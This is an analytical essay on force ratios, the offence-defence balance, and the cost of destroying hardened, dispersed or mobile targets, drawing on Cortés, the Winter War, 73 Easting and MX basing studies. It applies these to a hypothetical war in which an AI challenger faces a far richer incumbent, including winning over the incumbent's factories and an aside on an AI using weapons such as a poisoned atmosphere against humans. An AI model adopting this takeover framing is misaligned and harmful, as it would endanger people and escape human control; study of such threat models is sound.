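The Spanish conquests in the Americas look like the most extreme victories by a small force over a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and sixteen horses, and Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532. Each faced an empire of millions. Steel swords, armour and horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage in close combat. At Cajamarca they killed thousands of Atahualpa's largely unarmed followers without losing a man.

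Later events in Mexico show that the weapons could do little alone. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed more than half of his Spaniards in a single night, even though he had been reinforced since landing. He took the city in August 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and many tens of thousands of local soldiers, above all from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had failed to conquer. Between those dates, smallpox had killed a large part of the capital's population, including the emperor. Pizarro likewise arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, and recruited peoples the Incas had recently subdued.

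Counting everyone who fought on his side, Cortés was probably not outnumbered by much at the final siege, if at all. He had turned some of the empire's neighbours against it. Neither empire could strike at Spain, which kept sending ships, horses and gunpowder. A challenger could recruit allies as Cortés did only if the incumbent's industrial base contained factories, machines or people it could win over.

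### Terrain and skill

The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939 with about 45 times Finland's population and perhaps thirty times its output. Soviet troops in the central forests had to advance in long columns along a few snow-covered roads. Finnish ski troops cut the columns into pieces and destroyed them one at a time. Under Lanchester's square law, a force gains an advantage by fighting a divided enemy this way. Stalin had also executed or imprisoned many of his experienced officers shortly before the war. By the usual estimates, about 127,000 Soviet soldiers died or went missing, compared with some 26,000 Finns.

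In February 1940 the Red Army regrouped, brought up more artillery and broke through the main Finnish line on the Karelian isthmus. Finland asked for peace and gave up about a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had demanded before the war. It kept its independence because Stalin stopped there. He had set up a puppet government for Finland in December, so his aims had shrunk during the fighting, partly because of heavy losses and probably also because of the risk of British and French intervention. Soviet forces at their peak outnumbered the Finns by only about 2.5:1. Skill and terrain made conquering Finland bloodier, but they could not have stopped an enemy willing to accept the losses.

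The 1991 Gulf War is the clearest measure of what skill and technology can do together. A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with 240 of its 795,000 troops killed. The coalition was the stronger side overall, but some of its units were outnumbered where they fought. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) examines one such fight, the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American force with 68 armoured vehicles attacked a larger Iraqi Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire.

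Under Lanchester's equations, those losses imply an effectiveness multiplier of about 95 with the square law and 113 with the linear law. A challenger facing 10:1 odds needs a multiplier of 100 under the square law, so a multiplier close to that is physically possible, at least over a single afternoon.

The usual explanations for the result, better tanks and an enemy that gave up, don't fit. If better tanks had been responsible, the Marines, whose tanks were mostly a 1960s model, should have suffered more losses than the Army, but they suffered fewer. The Iraqi Republican Guard returned fire and counterattacked after dark. At the US Army's training centre in California, units with the best American tank usually lost mock battles to a highly practised opponent that simulated Soviet-built T-72s, the best tanks the Guard had.

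Biddle argues that technology and skill multiply each other. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which marked their positions without protecting them. Their outposts gave no warning. Thermal sights let American gunners see the sandbanks from far away, and weeks of air attack had taught Iraqi crews to sit in shelters, so that many tanks were empty when the attack began. He tested this with a detailed computer simulation of the battle:

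| Simulated change | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None (as it happened) | 2 |
| Iraqis correct one of the two errors | 2 to 5 |
| Iraqis correct both errors | almost 50 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and air supremacy | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out, as a poorly trained unit would | more than 25 |

When both errors were corrected in the simulation, Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. The Americans went from destroying 43 vehicles for each one they lost to destroying 0.6, with the same weapons. A simulation can't settle what a real Iraqi brigade would have done, but so large a change makes it doubtful that a small challenger could plan on a similar multiplier. It would depend on the incumbent making several mistakes at once and not fixing them after the first battle. Many Iraqi tanks were also empty only because the Coalition had bombed them almost unopposed for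 more than a month, which a much smaller side is unlikely to manage.

### When the stronger side fights to the end

Mack expected his argument to fail in wars where both sides fight for survival, and he gave the world wars and some civil wars as examples. The American Civil War fits this exception. The Confederate states had about nine million people, over a third of them enslaved, against some 22 million in the Union, and the North made about nine tenths of the country's manufactured goods. The Confederacy lost even though it needed only to avoid conquest, was defending a vast territory, and had better-led armies in Virginia for the first two years. It had hoped that Britain and France would intervene, or that Northern voters would tire of the war.

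In the American Civil War, the Union blockaded Southern ports, re-elected Abraham Lincoln in 1864 and kept fighting although it lost about 360,000 soldiers to the Confederacy's 260,000. Enslaved people escaped to Union lines in large numbers, and many enlisted, so the Confederacy lost part of its economic base to the Union. Federle and colleagues call the North's economic superiority decisive, though it took four years to decide the war.

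Japan's 1941 plan relied on something like Mack's mechanism. Japan would seize a perimeter of Pacific islands, make retaking them bloody, and wait for the Americans to settle. Arreguín-Toft cites the attack on Pearl Harbor as a "limited aims" strategy, in which a weaker country strikes first to cripple the enemy's ability to attack and then defends. But the strike convinced Americans that the war was worth fighting whatever the losses, and the Allies later demanded unconditional surrender from both Japan and Germany. Germany's skilled army and Japan's distant islands made the Allied victory slower and harder but did not prevent it.

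The table compares what each weaker side faced on paper with what its enemy used.

| Weaker side | Overall disadvantage | Disadvantage in forces used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1939–40 | 45:1 in population | 2.5:1 in troops | independent, lost a tenth of its land |
| North Vietnam, 1965–73 | 10:1 in population | about 2:1 in troops | American withdrawal |
| Chad, 1987 | perhaps 20:1 in output | about 1:1 in troops | won |
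| Ukraine, 2025 | 12:1 in output | 2.3:1 to 4:1 in military spending | holds four fifths of its land |
| Confederacy, 1861–65 | 9:1 in manufacturing, 2.4:1 in population | about 2:1 in soldiers enlisted | destroyed |
| Axis, 1942–44 | 2:1 to 3:1 in output | 2.6:1 to 4.7:1 in major weapons | destroyed |

Each survivor only ever faced a small part of its enemy's strength. But the Confederacy lost despite facing battlefield odds no worse than Finland's or Ukraine's, so a modest ratio on the battlefield was not enough for safety. The Union and the Allies kept replacing their losses until the enemy's army ceased to exist, whereas the Soviet Union in 1940 and the United States in 1973 decided that the remaining gains didn't justify more fighting.

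### Which causes were needed

Deciding what a country could not have done without is partly a matter of judgement, especially for Ukraine, whose war has not ended.

| Cause | Wars in which the weaker side needed it | Defeats in which it was also present |
|---|---|---|
| Limited aims of the stronger side | Finland, North Vietnam | none |
| Unequal commitment | North Vietnam, Ukraine, probably Chad | none |
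| Outside supply or local allies | North Vietnam, Chad, Ukraine, the Spanish conquests | Confederacy, which smuggled in British rifles |
| Concealment | North Vietnam | the Murids, until Russia felled the forests |
| Terrain | Finland | Confederacy, Japan |
| Skill or technology | Finland, Chad, the Spanish conquests | Confederacy, Germany, Japan |

The first two causes appear in none of the defeats, and the weaker side has the least control over them. It can inflict more losses, but its enemy decides how many to accept. This matters for a challenger because an incumbent that saw its rival as a threat to its existence would be closer to the Union's position than to that of the United States in Vietnam. Whether an AI incumbent would ever fight with limited commitment is a separate question.

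Of these causes, outside supply changes the resource ratio most directly, because it adds another country's output to the weaker side's own. A challenger has no foreign ally if the incumbent controls everything else. Its one substitute, following the Spanish example, is to take over parts of the incumbent's own base.

A weaker side could offset much of a 10:1 disadvantage in output by spending a larger share of its output on the war, but far less of a 100:1 disadvantage. If the incumbent spent 7.5 percent and the challenger 40 percent, like Russia and Ukraine in 2025, an output ratio of 10:1 would become a military spending ratio of 1.9:1. If forces were in proportion to spending, the challenger would then need an effectiveness multiplier of 1.9 under the linear law or 3.5 under the square law, which skilled armies have roughly managed. At 100:1, the same shares would leave a spending ratio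 of 19:1 and require multipliers of 19 and about 350. A challenger at 100:1 would face Ukraine's spending ratio of 2.3:1 only if the incumbent spent less than 1 percent of its output on the war and never chose to spend more.

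## Do terrain and scale favour the defender?

Finland's army held out for a winter partly because it was defending its own forests. Scholars of war discuss this kind of advantage in terms of the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance of success. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its modern form in 1978. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a $1 million defence, the balance is 3:1, and a challenger that only defends starts with an effectiveness multiplier of 3.

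### Two measures and a model

Describing the offense-defense balance with a single ratio assumes that the ratio stays the same at every scale. But if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, $3 billion may not be just enough to beat $1 billion. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, therefore defined two measures that can change with the amount D that the defender has invested. *Ratio-for-success* is the ratio of investments the attacker needs to achieve a given result, and *success-from-a-ratio* is how well the attacker does at a given ratio. Both come from a contest success function whose output can be any measure of success, such as territory taken.

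Their main example is a ground invasion. The front has N points where the attacker might strike, and no point has room for more than M units, because crowded forces block one another and make easy targets for artillery. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than B times as many units there as the defender. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly and has D/N units at each point. The attacker fills as many points as it can. At each full point, the force that gets through is

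M − B × D/N

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with an example that has ten points, each with room for one unit, and B = 2. If each side has 2 units, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker fills two points, loses 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 units at each, and gets 1.2 units through. The table repeats the calculation for other force sizes.

| Defender's force | Gets through if the attacker's force is equal | Attacking force needed to get 1 unit through | Attacker-to-defender ratio needed |
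|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 or more | 0 | no force is enough | none |

At first, growth on both sides helps the attacker, because it can send more units through gaps that the defender still can't fill. Against 2 defending units, a smaller attacking force gets a whole unit through, even though each defender is worth two attackers. Further growth helps the defender because it closes the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They suggest that the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944 fell somewhere in the middle of this pattern. Deception made the Germans spread out along the coast, and with much larger armies on both sides they could have guarded every likely beach.

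The last row appears to favour a challenger. Once it has 5 units, half a unit stands at each point, and the incumbent can't fit enough attackers into any point to win there, whether it owns 50 units or 500. The challenger's safety would then depend on the length of the front and not on R. This would reverse the result of Hirshleifer's difference form, in which the smaller side is ruined by growing at the same rate as the incumbent.

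However, the model has only one round of fighting. Its attrition rule implies that a first wave of 10 units, one at each point, would die while destroying all 5 defenders, so a second wave would face no opposition. Over many waves, an incumbent needs only B times the challenger's total force, and at 10:1 it has five times that. Garfinkel and Dafoe guess that extra rounds wouldn't usually change the basic pattern, though they hadn't explored this in depth. When the sides are very unequal, a full front mostly gives the challenger time between waves, which helps a lot if its factories can refill the line before the next wave arrives.

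They find the same pattern for software. If a system has ten unknown flaws and both sides search independently with equal effort, the attacker's usable flaws peak at an average of 2.5, when each side has found five, and fall to zero once the defender has found and fixed all ten. An incumbent with ten times the effort would find every flaw much sooner, so partial patching would protect a challenger very little.

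### Why drones might differ from missiles

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win at large scale wherever a defender can cover every route so densely that nothing gets past. They doubt that missile defence allows this. In a standard model, the attacker fires A missiles and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them. If each interceptor works with probability P and each surviving missile hits with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

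Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose interceptors work 70 percent of the time, the defender fires two at each missile, and every missile that survives hits. Then 100 missiles score 9 hits and 10,000 score 900, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. To prevent the extra hits, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, but interceptors packed that closely would get in each other's way and destroy one another.

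A swarm of defending drones might coordinate its movements closely, hover in one region, and attack several intruders in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and note that guns might matter more than counter-swarms. In their shorter essay *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they add that the effects of having more of an existing weapon are easier to forecast than the effects of a new kind of weapon. Most analysts before 1914 failed to recognize how much machine guns and barbed wire had already hurt attacking armies.

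For a challenger, the difference between drones and missiles matters more than the general pattern. Even if its drones could seal the challenger's airspace against other drones, the incumbent could send missiles.

### The three-to-one rule

The best-known estimate of the defender's advantage is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Its origin is obscure. *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019), a study by a US Army major, cites as early traces an 1863 letter in which Abraham Lincoln compared the forces needed to defend Richmond and Washington, and German doctrine at the time of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Under a 1955 American training manual for umpires of mock battles, an attacker should generally have 3:1 or 4:1 in firepower before advancing, and at least 5:1 against defenders behind cover. The Dupuy Institute thinks the manual writers were making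 up rules so that wargames could have a result.

The 3:1 rule has since meant several things. In the US Army's 1976 field manual, defenders could beat attackers at 3:1, and attackers needed at least 6:1. General William DePuy, who oversaw the manual, wrote that analysis of past battles had given 2.6, and that the Army used 3 because it was "a good round figure". A 1991 staff college text gave a defender an even chance of winning at 3:1.

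Battle records don't support any of these versions. The Dupuy Institute (2019) checked the rule against its own database of division-level battles from 1904 to 1991, counting how often attackers won. The last column of the table gives the attacker's chance of winning if it equalled the attacker's share of all soldiers in the battle, with no bonus for defenders, using the middle of each range.

| Attackers per defender | Battles | Attacker won | Raffle |
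|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.99 | 77 | 42% | 43% |
| 1.00–1.49 | 150 | 55% | 55% |
| 1.50–1.99 | 123 | 59% | 64% |
| 2.00–2.49 | 56 | 71% | 69% |
| 2.50–2.99 | 53 | 83% | 73% |
| 3.00–3.49 | 48 | 69% | 76% |
| 3.50–3.98 | 30 | 77% | 79% |
| 4.06–5.87 | 66 | 65% | 83% |
| 6.06–7.90 | 17 | 88% | 87% |
| 8.20–17.87 | 22 | 100% | 93% |

The raffle model fits the battle data surprisingly well. If each defender counted as three soldiers, attackers with a slight edge in numbers would win 29 percent of the time, but they won 55 percent. The model's largest error is at odds between 4:1 and 6:1, partly because in some of those battles a large force made only a small probing attack. Without those battles, the attackers' win rate in that range rises to 73 percent. All 22 attackers with odds around 10:1 won, as did two in the trimmed data with odds between 56:1 and 110:1.

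Yet these figures probably understate the value of defending, because commanders choose when to attack. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) lists 13 attackers who were outnumbered between two and four to one, and 54 percent of them won, presumably because they had better troops or had caught the enemy off guard. Christopher Lawrence, who runs the institute, still concluded from the same kind of records that defence is the stronger form of fighting. Using the records to estimate how much stronger would require accounting for troop quality and surprise.

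In the 1980s, American scholars argued over the rule because NATO expected to be outnumbered in Europe. John Mearsheimer thought the Soviet bloc couldn't win quickly, since its overall advantage would be at most about 2:1. Samuel Huntington replied that an attacker who moves fast and hides its intentions can get far more than 3:1 at the place it chooses, whatever the overall ratio. Joshua Epstein objected that nobody had settled what to count, and used Dupuy's battles to show that attackers often won without 3:1. Mearsheimer then said that the rule covered only attempts to break through a defensive line, which excluded many of those battles. Christian complains that each side could pick battles to suit its argument.

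Liang and Zhong (2025) try to give the rule a mathematical basis in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*. They start from Lanchester's square law, under which a 3:1 fight is even only if each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker. The figure drops to 6.12 if the attacker gives up after losing 30 percent of its force and the defender gives up after losing 50 percent.

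They then add chance, using a method from the physics of randomly moving particles, and calculate the probability that an attacking force of 60 beats 20 defenders. When the defenders are nine times as effective and both sides tolerate equal losses, this probability settles at about one half. The defenders need a greater advantage than that to win more often than they lose.

Under Lanchester's square law, the 3:1 rule requires each defender to be nine times as effective as each attacker, which is a large advantage to expect from a trench. The figure of nine comes from assuming that 3:1 is a draw, so the calculation doesn't derive the rule.

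### What the ground adds

Few people have measured the separate effects of terrain, distance and fortification, and the closest substitutes are planning figures. The Dupuy Institute's *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019) reproduces a current Army table in which a hasty defence can face odds of 2.5:1 and a prepared one 3:1, so time to dig in raises the odds a defender can face by only a fifth. Trevor Dupuy's combat model multiplied a defender's strength by about 1.3 for a hasty position, about 1.6 for a fortified one, and up to about 1.5 for rugged country. A fortified army in the most rugged country would therefore fight as if it were about 2.4 times its size. The institute describes his numbers as modelling constructs, although they drew on a good deal of historical research.

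Iwo Jima offers a rough check, since the Japanese there fought from bunkers and tunnels. Their multiplier was about 5 under the square law, enough to match a force about 2.2 times as large, and 1 under the linear law, which means no advantage. Both estimates combine the effect of the tunnels with every other difference between the two sides, including American ships and aircraft. The Dupuy Institute counted 20 American attacks on Japanese forces in 1945 at odds between 1.4:1 and 2.9:1, none of which failed. Burying machines may protect them much better than tunnels protected soldiers, but that depends on the cost of digging relative to the cost of weapons that can hit buried targets.

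Water can stop even a strong army. In 1940 Germany drove the British army out of France but could not follow it across the Channel. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, attributes what Mearsheimer calls the "stopping power of water" to cost. The money that would arm two soldiers to cross a land border might arm and transport only one marine by sea. But the effect depends on technology. Aircraft carriers weakened it, anti-ship missiles partly restored it, and it does not apply to intercontinental missiles.

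Distance works similarly, since a force that travels farther uses more of its strength on fuel, transport and guards. Suppose, for illustration, that an army loses a fifth of its remaining strength every thousand kilometres. A 10:1 advantage would disappear after about 10,000 kilometres, and a 100:1 advantage after about 20,000, roughly the greatest distance between two places on Earth. A challenger couldn't count on this protection, because an incumbent that runs most of the world's industry probably has factories near any challenger.

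Depth, the space behind the front, lets a defender retreat while inflicting losses on the attacker at each step. The Army's table allows a force that is only trying to delay the enemy to face odds of 6:1, compared with 3:1 for a force that must hold its ground. In the Second World War, the Soviet Union lost territory where more than a third of its people had lived and kept fighting. A challenger with a few mines and one chip plant has almost nothing it could give up and still fight.

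### Does the balance exist?

Some scholars think it is a mistake to argue over the size of the defender's advantage, and Blagden reviews several of their objections. Stephen Biddle considers a ratio of investments impossible to measure and prefers countable measures, such as attackers lost per defender or per unit of territory. Keir Lieber disputes the usual claim that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Defenders need mobility to rush reserves to a threatened point, and attackers need firepower to break a line. Even a fortress can help an aggressor by freeing its garrison to attack somewhere else. Others argue that a state with enough reason to fight will do so with whatever weapons exist.

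Blagden answers that the ease of attacking must affect whether anyone chooses to attack, even if it doesn't cause the dispute. He also thinks that the effect of technology can't be judged apart from the place and the people using it. Thermal cameras might have made Vietnam's jungle much less of an obstacle to the Americans. This seems right, and it makes a standard multiplier for defence less reliable. In Biddle's simulation of 73 Easting, correcting two Iraqi mistakes changed the ratio of losses about seventyfold, far more than a factor of 3.

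*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, an essay about AI and humanity, also argues that the balance depends on the particular pair of opponents rather than the era. A brief advantage may be enough for an attacker, because defence recovering a decade later doesn't help a people already conquered. The essay adds that an AI could use weapons against humans, such as a poisoned atmosphere, from which it had little need to protect itself. Two AIs would have less of that asymmetry, since both depend on chips and power plants. A weapon that worked on the challenger's would probably work on the incumbent's, if the challenger survived long enough to copy it.

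### A multiplier of 3 in the two running cases

Suppose the traditional figure is right and one unit of defence matches three units of attack. The table shows the quality the challenger would still need in each running case, first when it defends and then when it attacks an incumbent with the same advantage. Quality here means the effectiveness of each of the challenger's machines, excluding any advantage from defending.

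| | 10:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger defends: odds it faces | 3.3:1 | 33:1 |
| Quality still needed, linear law | 3.3 | 33 |
| Quality still needed, square law | 11 | 1,100 |
| Challenger attacks: odds it faces | 30:1 | 300:1 |
| Quality needed, linear law | 30 | 300 |
| Quality needed, square law | 900 | 90,000 |

A defensive multiplier of 3 doesn't save the challenger from an incumbent that uses everything it has, but it does mean the incumbent must send a larger force to win. At a resource ratio of 10:1, a fully mobilised challenger holds if the incumbent sends less than 30 percent of its strength. At 100:1, the threshold falls to 3 percent. Most weaker sides that survived in the past faced less than 30 percent of their enemy's strength, but an incumbent could easily spare 3 percent.

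If the challenger must attack, the same multiplier favours the incumbent, which needs only a third of the challenger's force at a site to stop an assault by all of it. With ten times the challenger's resources, the incumbent can protect 30 sites this strongly, and with a hundred times, 300. A real industrial base has many more mines, power stations and factories than that, so some must be guarded more weakly, and the challenger could break into those.

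Breaking in wouldn't win the war. If the incumbent spreads its defenders evenly and losses follow the linear law, a challenger that uses up its entire force takes about 3 percent of the incumbent's sites at 10:1 and 0.3 percent at 100:1. The challenger would do much better if a few sites made something the rest of the incumbent's industry needed to run, and the incumbent hadn't guarded them more heavily.

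## What does it cost to destroy hardened, dispersed or mobile targets?

An incumbent attacking a challenger's industrial base has to turn its surplus into weapons that find, reach and destroy particular machines, and the challenger can make that expensive. The *cost-exchange ratio* is what the attacker spends divided by the value of what it destroys. When the ratio is above 1, the attacker spends more than the defender loses.

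A richer attacker can destroy all of a defender's targets even when each one costs more to destroy than to build. Suppose an incumbent has R times the output of a challenger and both spend the same share of it, the incumbent on weapons and the challenger on the things those weapons are aimed at. The incumbent can destroy everything the challenger builds unless targets cost more than R times as much to destroy as to build. That threshold is ten times the cost of building the target at an output ratio of 10:1, and a hundred times at 100:1.

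### Four ways to raise the price

Let each shot cost c and destroy its target with probability p. The attacker then fires 1/p shots per target on average, provided it can see when to stop. If the defender surrounds each real target with n − 1 decoys that look the same, the attacker needs n/p shots for each real one it destroys. It also destroys the decoys, which cost the defender d each. If the real target is worth v, the cost-exchange ratio is

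n × c / (p × (v + (n − 1) × d))

Hardening lowers p, and dispersal lowers v. Movement works like decoys because it multiplies the places where the target might be. If a truck drives at speed s and the attacker last saw it a time t ago, it could be anywhere in a circle of radius st. If each warhead kills everything within distance r, covering that circle takes about (st/r)² warheads.

The table uses invented prices. Each missile costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of destroying a stationary target. The moving truck drives at 30 kilometres an hour, and any missile that lands within 100 metres destroys it.

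| Target | Missiles per kill | Value destroyed | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed factory | 2 | $100 million | 0.02 |
| Hardened: the same factory underground, where one missile in ten gets through | 10 | $100 million | 0.1 |
| Dispersed: the same factory split among 50 sites | 2 per site | $2 million per site | 1 |
| Mobile: launcher truck last seen a minute ago | 25 | $5 million | 5 |
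| Decoyed: parked launcher with nine $100,000 decoys | 20 | $5.9 million | 3.4 |

None of these targets would protect a challenger at 10:1. The underground factory would reach a ratio of 10 only if at most one missile in a thousand got through, and the dispersed factory only if its owner split it among 500 sites. The launcher does far better when the attacker's information is older. If it is ten minutes old, covering the circle takes 2,500 missiles, for a ratio of 500. Adding decoys can't raise the ratio above the price of killing one decoy divided by the price of making it, which is 20 here.

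Hardening has the weakest record of the four. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough by the mid-1980s to destroy over 90 percent of American missiles in concrete silos, using about 2,000 of some 6,000 warheads. They concluded that no fixed target in a known location could be made hard enough to survive. Conventional bombs have improved too. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped twelve 13.6-tonne bombs down two shafts at Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, so that each bomb deepened the hole for the next. Analysts disagreed about how much of the plant survived. Dropping bombs down the same shaft also breaks the formula's assumption that every shot has the same chance of destroying the target.

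### Splitting up the German aircraft industry

In the last week of February 1944, American and British bombers attacked the German aircraft industry with about 3,600 tons of bombs. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American inquiry after the war, found that the raids damaged or destroyed three quarters of the buildings in plants that made 90 percent of Germany's aircraft. Yet the German air force took delivery of almost 40,000 aircraft that year, compared with about 15,600 in 1942.

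Machine tools had survived under the rubble much better than the buildings around them, so the Germans moved them, breaking up 27 large complexes into 729 smaller plants, some in forests and tunnels. Wrecking one average site had previously destroyed a twenty-seventh of the industry, and now destroyed a 729th. Destroying a given share of the industry therefore took 27 times as many such raids, even if the bombers could find every site. If the attacker had originally spent about as much as the value of what it destroyed, this increase would more than offset a 10:1 advantage in resources, but would not nearly offset a 100:1 advantage.

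The aircraft figures make dispersal look somewhat more effective than it was, because Germany was also adopting mass production and switching from bombers to small fighters, which are quicker to build. Dispersal made the industry depend on railways to carry parts between hundreds of sites. Fighter output peaked in September 1944 and fell as the Allies attacked the rail network that autumn. A dispersed AI-run base would have the same weakness wherever its sites can't make everything they need.

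### Hunting launchers in the desert

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 modified Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from about three dozen mobile launchers. Crews drove out of hiding, fired and left within minutes. The US-led coalition controlled the sky and flew about 1,500 strikes against missile-related targets, but only about 215 of them targeted the launchers.

In the 1991 Gulf War, aircrews reported destroying around 80 Scud launchers, more than twice as many as Iraq was thought to have. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official review, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Some of the wrecks were decoys, and others were ordinary trucks. Patrolling pilots saw Scud launches on 42 occasions but got close enough to release weapons on only eight. Because no kills were confirmed, the cost-exchange ratio has no upper limit.

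Still, launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to little more than one a day afterward, probably in part because crews spent more time hiding. Being forced to hide may matter more to an industrial base that is trying to grow than to an army that only has to keep firing.

Mobility protects launchers only while they are out moving. Hobson compared ways to base nuclear missiles at the end of the Cold War and found that mobile missiles were secure if they spread at random over large areas of land. If they stayed in known garrisons, one to three submarines could destroy a force with 500 warheads at short notice. Keeping missiles dispersed uses fuel, ties up crews and wears out equipment every day, even if nobody attacks.

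### The shell game

The MX, a large American missile, carried ten warheads. Two Soviet warheads would probably have destroyed all ten in an ordinary silo, a cost-exchange ratio of 0.2 counted in warheads. Planners in the 1970s therefore proposed building thousands of concrete shelters and secretly moving a few hundred missiles among them.

Soule and Davison priced a version with 310 missiles and 5,500 shelters, spaced far enough apart that one warhead could destroy only one shelter. The Soviet Union would have had to send about 18 warheads for each missile, or 21 if 15 percent failed, which raises the ratio from 0.2 to about 2. The system would have cost $35 billion in 1980 dollars, including twelve and a half years of operation, and left the United States with 1,000 warheads after a Soviet attack. The first 500 surviving warheads would have cost $31 billion. Increasing the number of survivors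 from 1,000 to 2,000 would have added $6 billion, because most of the money was needed to absorb the Soviet attack.

The price therefore depended on the size of the attacker's arsenal:

| Soviet warheads | Cost of keeping 1,000 American warheads |
|---|---|
| 3,900 | $27 billion |
| 5,928 | $35 billion |
| 8,200 | $41 billion |
| 9,100 | $45 billion |
| 15,000 (smaller warheads) | $48 billion |
| 23,000 (smaller warheads) | $63 billion |

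Each extra Soviet warhead, measured from the 5,928-warhead case, would have cost the United States between $1.4 million and $3.2 million to offset. The United States could tolerate this race because the two economies were close enough in size. A challenger would find it much harder, because an incumbent with R times its output could buy R times as many warheads. An extra shelter would cost up to $2.5 million on Soule and Davison's figures. For the challenger's shelters to keep pace when both sides spend equal shares of output, each delivered warhead would have to cost the incumbent $25 million at an output ratio of 10:1 and $250 million at 100:1.

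A defender that hides its missiles among empty shelters can place an interceptor beside each missile. The attacker doesn't know which shelters are defended, so it must send a second warhead to every one. With 18 shelters per missile, one reliable interceptor forces the attacker to use 18 extra warheads. Soule and Davison thought that defending the missiles might cost less than adding shelters if the Soviet arsenal grew very large, although a treaty restricted such defences at the time.

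The shelter scheme depended on secrecy. If the Soviet Union had learned which shelters held missiles, about 620 warheads would have been enough to destroy the whole force. The United States also wanted Soviet satellites to be able to count its missiles for arms control, so the design included openings in the shelter roofs. Congress's auditors at GAO thought the openings unnecessary, and warned in 1981 that nobody could predict how many shelters the system would need or what it would cost. President Carter approved a plan to hide 200 missiles among about 4,600 shelters, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*. President Reagan dropped the plan in 1981, and the United States eventually put fifty MX missiles in ordinary silos.

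### Submarines

*MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found five workable ways to base the missile, each with serious risks, high cost or other drawbacks. One was a fleet of 51 small submarines carrying four missiles each. The chapter *Small Submarine Basing of MX* works out what it would take to sink them.

A nuclear weapon exploding in deep water might destroy a submarine up to five miles away, so each weapon would cover about 75 square miles. The submarines would patrol about three million square miles, and an attacker who knew nothing about their positions would need over 30,000 weapons to cover that area. If it fired 2,300, the number the chapter assumes the Soviet Union could spare, it would sink two or three submarines carrying a total of 80 to 120 warheads, using 19 to 29 warheads for each one it destroyed.

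Searching first helps, but less with each additional submarine. In the chapter's example, 100 aircraft or sonar ships together find one submarine an hour. A submarine moving at five knots could be up to five nautical miles away after an hour and ten after two, so the attacker needs one weapon for the submarine it found an hour ago, four for the one it found two hours ago, then nine, then sixteen. The first 20 submarines take 2,870 weapons, or 3.6 for every warhead sunk. The next five take 13 for every warhead, and the five after that almost 20.

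Attacking false alarms can take more weapons than attacking the submarines. If the searchers sighted each submarine about once a day and made one false sighting per 100,000 square miles, the attacker would also have to bomb 20 to 30 patches of empty sea, which would take 10,000 to 15,000 weapons.

At 10:1, these prices protect the submarines only if the incumbent searches badly. Bombing blindly would take 19 to 29 warheads per submarine destroyed, which is more than it could afford. But with the search the chapter imagines, which assumes almost no false alarms, it could sink the first 30 submarines with an average of about eight warheads each. At 100:1 it could afford either attack. Submarines protect weapons, not factories, so they matter more for deterrence than for keeping an industrial base alive.

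### Nitze's rule and Golden Dome

The same accounting applies when the target is a missile in flight. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, announced in February 1985 that the United States would deploy missile defences only if they worked, could survive attack, and were "cost effective at the margin". The last condition means an added unit of defence must cost less than the added offence it stops. Otherwise the opponent can simply build more missiles. A deputy secretary of state noted in a memo that month, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces, that Soviet officials were already saying they would.

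According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), the rule was also useful in bureaucratic fights over Reagan's planned missile shield. The shield couldn't meet the rule, so it remained available as a bargaining chip, and its supporters found it hard to object to such a reasonable standard.

Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects that nobody applies Nitze's rule to other weapons. An aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it surely costs far less. He also argues that stopping ten warheads headed for American cities would be worth much more than the warheads cost, which is true but doesn't help a defender that runs out of interceptors. His most relevant objection here is that the rule assumes the opponent has money to keep building. A challenger with a hundredth of the incumbent's resources might well be unable to, so the incumbent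 could break the rule and still win the race. When the sides are unequal, the incumbent's defence only has to cost less than R times as much as the offence it stops.

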